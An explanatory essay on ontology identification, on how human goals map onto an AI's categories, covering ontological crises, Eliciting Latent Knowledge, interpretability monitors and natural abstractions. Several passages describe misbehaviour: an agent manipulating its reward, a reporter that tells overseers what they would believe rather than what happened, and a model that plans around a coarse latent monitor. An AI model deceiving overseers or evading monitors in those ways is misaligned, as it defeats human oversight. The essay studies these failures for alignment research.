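Existing comparisons don't settle whether models divide things more finely or more coarsely than people do. Some mismatches are harmless when someone gives an AI a goal, but others make the goal impossible to state using the AI's groups. If an AI keeps robins and penguins in separate groups, "protect birds" can become "protect both groups". If it groups penguins with seals, no combination of its groups includes all the birds without also including seals.

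An agent's ontology is the set of objects and categories it takes the world to contain. Ontology identification, the problem of connecting a human goal to an AI's ontology, began as a question about agents whose ontologies change.

### A goal whose terms disappear

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is a function U that assigns a value to each state in its ontology. Suppose the agent knows classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, U no longer assigns a value to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

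One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for what people want to happen in the world, and the agent may manipulate the reward.

De Blanc instead translates each state of the new ontology, O₁, into the old one, O₀, and uses the old values. The translation φ gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state, and the new goal, U∘φ, is the average old value under those probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and looks for the pair that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. If Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A the probabilities of each observation in each state, the aim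 is

$$\phi^{-1}T_0^{x}\phi\approx T_1^{x},\qquad A_0\phi\approx A_1$$

and the same with the two models swapped. The left-hand condition means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give the new model's own prediction.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. A simple search found the translation in this table, and the last column shows what it would do to a different goal:

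| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal, since only the new right end has a value of 1, but it makes the other goal ambiguous. The new model has more cells, but it doesn't refine the old one, because its middle cell corresponds about equally to two old cells. The middle cell's value of 0.503 is a compromise between them, and neither model determines whether standing there achieves that goal.

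De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also matches states only by how they behave, so it can't settle cases where people would care about a difference that doesn't affect the predictions.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI safety website, describes an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems easy to define as maximizing the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty comes from stating the goal.

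We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since physics may find something beneath quarks. Even if we do know, we may be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model, because the agent could predict its camera images using any computer program that fits the data. There is no general method for locating the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

Suppose programmers who know only pre-nuclear physics avoid the second difficulty by letting the agent consider only worlds made of classical atoms. Its utility function can then count carbon atoms directly. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, the agent can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a huge computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

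A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and would keep its goal. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. This answer is also incomplete, because physicists divide carbon into isotopes, such as carbon-12 and the heavier carbon-14, which form the same bonds. The old goal didn't distinguish between them, so someone has to decide whether carbon-14 counts toward it.

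New physics is an extreme case. According to Arbital, an agent with limited computing power would probably change its most efficient way of representing diamonds long before it changed its view of what they are made of.

### Three ways in which the level of detail can change

In the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is several problems, some harder than others. For changes in granularity, Pärnpuu distinguishes three cases.

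A mismatch is easiest to handle when a bridge law connects a term in one theory to a term in another. For example, the molecular theory of heat connects temperature to the motion of molecules, so a goal about a room's temperature becomes a goal about the motion of its molecules.

Harder cases involve multiple realizability, where different things at a lower level can produce the same thing at a higher level. For example, several combinations of genes can give a person blue eyes. An agent that knew of only one combination, and translated "blue eyes" into it, would not notice that the translation left some people out.

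The hardest case is incommensurability, in which the old theory's concepts have no logical counterpart in the new one. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu gives the example of the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity. An agent would have to reinterpret concepts such as mass, which Pärnpuu thinks requires understanding both theories.

This ranking reflects how hard it is to find a translation, not whether one exists. If genes and anything else that affects eye colour together determine whether eyes are blue, then "blue eyes" has an exact translation, which is a long list of the combinations that produce them. Even when two concepts are incommensurable, the mismatch may not matter to a particular goal. Newton's and Einstein's theories both describe where the planets go, so a goal about a planet's position could survive a change from one theory to the other, though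 a goal about its mass might not.

### When an exact translation exists

Let U(x) be the value that a human goal gives to case x, and v(x) the model's category for that case. An exact translation is a function W that assigns a value to each of the model's categories and always agrees with the goal:

$$W(v(x))=U(x)\quad\text{for every case }x$$

Such a function exists if and only if all the cases in each model category have the same value under the goal. If W exists and x and y are in the same category, then U(x) = W(v(x)) = W(v(y)) = U(y). Conversely, if all the cases in each category have the same value, we can define W for each category as that value, and then W(v(x)) = U(x) for every case x.

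Finer categories always pass this test. If the model's partition refines the human one, each of its groups lies inside one human category, and a goal over human categories gives everything in that group the same value. Merging may or may not prevent a translation, depending on the goal. The six items from the start make this clear:

| Model's groups | "Protect birds" | "Protect animals" |
|---|---|---|
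| robin / penguin / bat, seal / hammer, saw | possible | possible |
| robin, penguin, bat, seal / hammer, saw | impossible | possible |
| robin, bat / penguin, seal / hammer, saw | impossible | possible |

Refinement is therefore sufficient for any one goal but not necessary. It is necessary if people want to be able to state every possible goal over their categories, because one such goal gives each category a different value. The merging score between the partitions must then be zero, but the splitting score can take any value.

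For a particular goal, it is better to combine the human categories that have equal value under that goal before calculating merging. In the earlier example of eight animals, the merging score was 0.5 bits because one of the model's groups contained both fish and mammals. If the goal is to protect only birds, fish and mammals have the same value and the score falls to zero. The score stays at 0.5 bits if the goal is to protect whales and dolphins while allowing fishing.

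The test has to use everything the model represents that the goal could refer to. A model might group penguins with seals by how they move, but also represent whether an animal has feathers. The combination "swims and has feathers" then picks out the penguin, and the goal can be defined in terms of it. So finding two categories merged in one clustering of a model's activations, or at one level of a tree, doesn't prove that a translation is impossible.

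Models often represent properties as matters of degree. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation between two such ontologies as a linear function from the feature values in one to those in the other. For example, adding the values of a robin feature and a penguin feature could give the value of a bird feature. This kind of translation also can't distinguish two cases that have identical feature values in the first ontology, because a function always gives the same output for the same input.

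### Finding the translation and extending it

The proof shows that a translation exists for finer categories but doesn't provide it. With 20 model categories and a goal that only distinguishes wanted from unwanted, there are 2²⁰ possible translations, or about a million. Labelling one case from each category would identify the right translation. But if a model has 1,000 equally common categories and people label random cases, about 37% of the categories will still be unlabelled after 1,000 labels, and about seven categories after 5,000. Real categories aren't equally common, and one that makes up only one case in a million may never be labelled.

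People can also label cases wrongly because they can't see what matters. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on why human values are hard to specify, describes an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide, but the pictures don't show it, so the person rates the worlds about equally. The person values these worlds very differently, but an AI trained on the ratings would learn to treat them as about equal, even if its own model distinguishes them.

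A goal may also have to cover a distinction that nobody considered when writing it, as when an agent learns about isotopes. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we describe people by their brain regions and mental abilities, chimpanzees have some of these and lack others. We can't work out from facts about brains how much to care about chimpanzees, so choosing how to translate the goal includes a moral decision.

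An AI could ask people about such cases, which Arbital describes as an obvious idea, but it needs a concept of the people to ask. If its programmers defined people as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has to solve the same problem before it can find anyone to consult.

### What an optimiser does with a merged category

When a goal can't be translated exactly into the model's categories, the obvious substitute is to give each category the average value of its members. How well this works depends on how the AI chooses among those members.

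Suppose a town wants more nest boxes for birds and asks an AI to choose from 1,000 possible boxes. The AI's model has a single category for boxes that small flying animals would use. Of these, 900 would attract birds and 100 would attract bats, so the category is 90% wanted and 10% unwanted. A bird box costs between 10 and 20 dollars and a bat box between 5 and 15, with the costs spread evenly over each range. The AI buys every box up to a price limit:

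| Price limit | Bird boxes | Bat boxes | Share unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| $15 | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| $12 | 180 | 70 | 28% |
| $11 | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| $10 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The category and the value the AI gives each box stay the same throughout. The error grows because the AI looks for the cheapest members of the category, and the town doesn't want most of those. The AI estimates that the last row contains 45 bird boxes.

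The share could also fall if bat boxes were the expensive ones, because a lower limit would remove them first. It stays at 10% only if cost has nothing to do with whether a box is wanted, so we can't infer how accurate a category will be among the things an optimiser selects from its average accuracy. A random check of the category can also miss the problem, since 20 boxes picked at random would all be bird boxes about 12% of the time. Checking 20 of the boxes the AI bought would be far more informative, especially at the low limits.

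This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. A follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, argues that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough to optimise. That seems right for strong optimisation, but the top row shows that weak selection can leave the error unchanged. How much merging people can tolerate therefore depends on how selective the AI is.

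An error in translating a finer category can cause the same problem. If the model has separate categories for bird boxes and bat boxes but someone mistakenly labels the bat boxes as wanted, the AI will buy them just as readily. Correcting the label fixes this, whereas a merged category remains a problem until the model learns to tell the boxes apart.

### Asking the model what it knows

People could ask the AI questions in human categories and choose between plans based on its answers, instead of writing a goal in the AI's categories. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train a model to answer such questions honestly. ARC, the research group that published it, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

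"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. People pick the plan whose forecast looks best, but in that plan a thief might take the diamond and fake the camera image. If the predictor represents the theft, a second part, the reporter, could use that information to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

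Training might produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of those places contains it. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and reports that.

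People can label only the situations they understand, and in those both reporters give the same answers. The reporters' answers differ when a theft is too clever for people to detect, which is when honest answers matter most. If the labellers make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

Splitting makes the direct translator harder to learn. Penalising complicated reporters favours the translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that the size of that model is fixed, while the translator can grow with the predictor. A predictor that represents rigid bodies needs a fairly simple translation into "the number of people in the room". A predictor that represents molecules, atoms or fields may need a much longer translation, and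 at some point the human simulator becomes simpler.

Penalising computing time has a similar weakness. The translator has an advantage because it can reuse the predictor's work, but looking up an answer in a model with trillions of parts may take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen set of training questions could preserve this advantage. They want a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that failure is possible without estimating how likely it is.

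Merging, by contrast, can remove information that a direct translator needs. If a real diamond and a perfect fake always look the same on camera, a predictor trained only to forecast the video does not need to distinguish them once the swap is over, and might represent both as "diamond-like object on the pedestal". A direct translator could then give at best a probability that the diamond is real. The human simulator needs only the video, so it would work as before and confidently answer that the diamond is there.

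Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model internally represents the correct one, so this case falls outside their problem. It needs a different remedy, such as putting a scale under the pedestal and training the predictor to forecast its readings too. If the fake is lighter, representing it separately would then improve the predictor's forecasts. But adding sensors doesn't make it easier to translate a distinction the model already represents, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that sensors alone would be enough against an AI capable of very sophisticated tampering.

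An AI's concepts can also be higher-level than ours, as when it predicts how a society will behave using principles that don't refer to individual people. But Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal steps are neither finer nor coarser than our concepts and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. The refinement test still applies to such a model, since it only requires that cases with different values have different representations. But passing the test would not help much if the translation were too long for anyone to find.

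### Merges in a dictionary and merges in the model

If two cases have identical activations, they must also have identical latents. But a dictionary that uses the same latents for bird boxes and bat boxes may have discarded a difference that the model keeps, so we can't conclude from the shared latents that the model can't represent the goal.

If a dictionary's latents are coarser than the model's own concepts, that is a reason to distrust a monitor built on the dictionary. Suppose someone watches an AI's latents while it plans, and the only relevant latent covers boxes for small flying animals. If the model itself distinguishes the types of box, it can deliberately plan to buy only bat boxes, and the monitor will show the same latent as for a good plan. The model's finer knowledge makes the problem worse here, because the AI can act on a difference that the monitor doesn't show.

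Splitting in a dictionary can also cause a monitor to miss harmful plans. For example, a monitor for plans that harm birds might use a general bird latent that doesn't activate on penguins because of absorption. It would then miss plans that harm penguins, even if the model classes penguins as birds. Monitoring the penguin latent as well would fix this, but only if someone knows that the bird latent excludes penguins.

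What to do depends on where the distinction disappears:

| Activations differ | Latents differ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a monitor can use the latents, if the model uses the distinction too |
| yes | no | the monitor needs a probe or another dictionary |
| no | no | no monitor at this layer can tell the cases apart |

A probe with the controls described earlier can distinguish cases in the middle row from those in the bottom row. For cases in the bottom row, it is worth checking other layers before retraining the model, because the distinction may appear later in the network or have been present earlier. For a monitor, it makes sense to run these checks on the distinctions the goal depends on and to ignore merges between things that are equally valuable under that goal.

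### The argument that minds converge

The main reason to expect few harmful mismatches is researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world's structure favors certain summaries, and many different minds will learn them. If "bird" is one of these summaries, an AI should have a concept of birds that we can refer to.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of the idea by other researchers, sets out the argument that minds with different goals should end up with similar summaries of the world. No mind can track every detail, so it has to discard most of them. Some summaries are much more useful than others, because most details have no predictable effect on anything far away. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs moves. The same summary would be useful for many other purposes.

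Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a latent, in a broader sense than a unit of a sparse autoencoder. A person's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
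- Either part alone is enough to work out its value.

Temperature is an example. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either part gives the temperature of both. The other details of the two parts are nearly independent.

If the person's variable is a natural latent, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given the AI's variable, then the AI's variable determines the person's. Given the AI's variable, anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But the person's variable can be calculated from either, with the same result. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so the person's variable is fixed once the AI's is known.

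In partition terms, the AI's categories then refine the person's, as required for a goal. The guarantee also holds approximately. In one example, the two parts are batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and the person's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, and the theorem guarantees that an AI's estimate based on the coin's true bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

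Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If the person's variable can't be read from X₁ alone, an AI could use X₁ as its hidden variable. This satisfies the requirement on the AI but doesn't determine the person's variable. So only natural latents are guaranteed a translation, although other concepts may happen to have one.

### One level of detail or many

The theorem applies to a particular choice of X₁ and X₂, and different choices can give natural latents at different levels of detail. Suppose someone picks a bird species at random and then observes two independently chosen birds of that species. Either bird reveals the species, and nothing else connects them, so the species is a natural latent. If they instead pick a broader group, such as penguins or songbirds, and observe two birds chosen independently from the whole group, then the group is the natural latent. Both fit the definition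 exactly, so the mathematics supports "emperor penguin" and "penguin" equally well.

An AI that had to explain only pairs of the second kind could represent the group and ignore the species. It would meet the theorem's conditions but still merge emperor penguins with king penguins, which would matter to anyone who wanted to protect only one of the two species.

*Natural Abstractions* claims that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions, so one mind may have concepts that another lacks. It also claims that the available abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind might track a gear's speed or its temperature, for example, but we wouldn't expect it to track an arbitrary weighted sum of the two. If both claims are right, two minds' concepts should rarely differ in small, hidden ways, but one mind could still have "bird" without "penguin", or the other way round.

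Two languages can divide colours differently without either being wrong, because the most efficient number of categories depends on how important accuracy is. Likewise, two AIs could learn equally good summaries of animals at different levels of detail because they are penalised differently for mistakes.

### Evidence from comparisons between models

*Natural Abstractions* found mixed evidence from neural networks. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But one early study found features that didn't recur in other networks, and BERT language models from separate training runs generalised differently to new tasks.

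In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it, because wider and deeper models tend to get higher similarity scores whether or not their representations match. After correcting for this, the paper found little evidence that models agree on the overall arrangement of items, but clear evidence that they agree on which items are close neighbours.

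*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two questions, because the neighbour test measures only which items are related, while the overall tests also depend on how far apart they are. The researchers compared 12 language models with 17 image models, or 204 pairs, on 1,024 images and their matching texts. Besides each item's ten nearest neighbours, they looked at the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, which covers the whole collection instead of small neighbourhoods.

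All 204 pairs shared more neighbours and more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. Agreement fell when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match. With a moderate requirement, the neighbour and link scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values, and with a stricter one both fell below 6%. The requirement can only lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is better evidence that lengths don't converge. However, even the moderate requirement is demanding, since a link whose length differs by about 10% gets only 37% of full credit. The lengths may therefore be fairly similar without being the same.

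Even small differences can change the groups, though. The minimum spanning tree contains everything needed for the kind of clustering that joins groups by their closest members. Suppose that two models place four animals along a line in the same order, with these distances between neighbours:

| Model | Robin to sparrow | Sparrow to penguin | Penguin to seal | Groups after removing links above 2.5 |
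|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | robin, sparrow, penguin / seal |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | robin, sparrow / penguin, seal |

Both models have the same three links, so they agree perfectly on the measure that You et al. found to converge. But model A groups the birds together, while model B groups the penguin with the seal. Two models share a whole hierarchy only if their links are also in the same order of length, and they share a level of detail only if their widest gaps are in the same place. The 2026 results don't establish that models meet either condition.

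They also compare models with one another rather than with people. Two models could agree on a category that cuts across human categories, and convergence would then make the mismatch more widespread.

### Whether the convergence would last

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis accept that minds converge on shared abstractions, but *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes this almost entirely to similarities between the minds themselves. Charlie Steiner, a critic mentioned in *Natural Abstractions*, suspects that there may be so many similar abstractions that we couldn't tell which one an AI has just from knowing that they are natural.

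*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which lack one, evolved quite differently. Minds should share concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, and may stop sharing them when those conditions change. A commenter replies that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to nearly every mind, but still doubts that the human concept of "good" is natural in this sense.

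The two views differ on what happens when an AI optimises for a concept. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but adding what looks to people like faint noise can make a classifier label the apple a toaster with high confidence. Searching for the image that a classifier rates as most like an apple also leads to images that people wouldn't call apples. The classifier's concept matches ours on the images that usually occur, but not on those that an optimiser would find. Similarly, someone who looks for the cheapest item in the category that is 90% bird boxes would find something other than a bird box.

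The mismatch isn't inevitable. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of each image at once. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For instance, an elephant image altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. So the human-like concept depended on the classifier's design, which is easier to explain if convergence comes from shared pressures than if the world alone determines the concepts.

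The same kind of search could test a concept before anyone relies on it in a goal. Researchers could look for the inputs a model rates most strongly as birds, or the methods it rates as the easiest for increasing the number of birds, and ask people whether they would count the results as birds. A model with a single concept for birds and bats might pass a test on ordinary photographs but fail this one.
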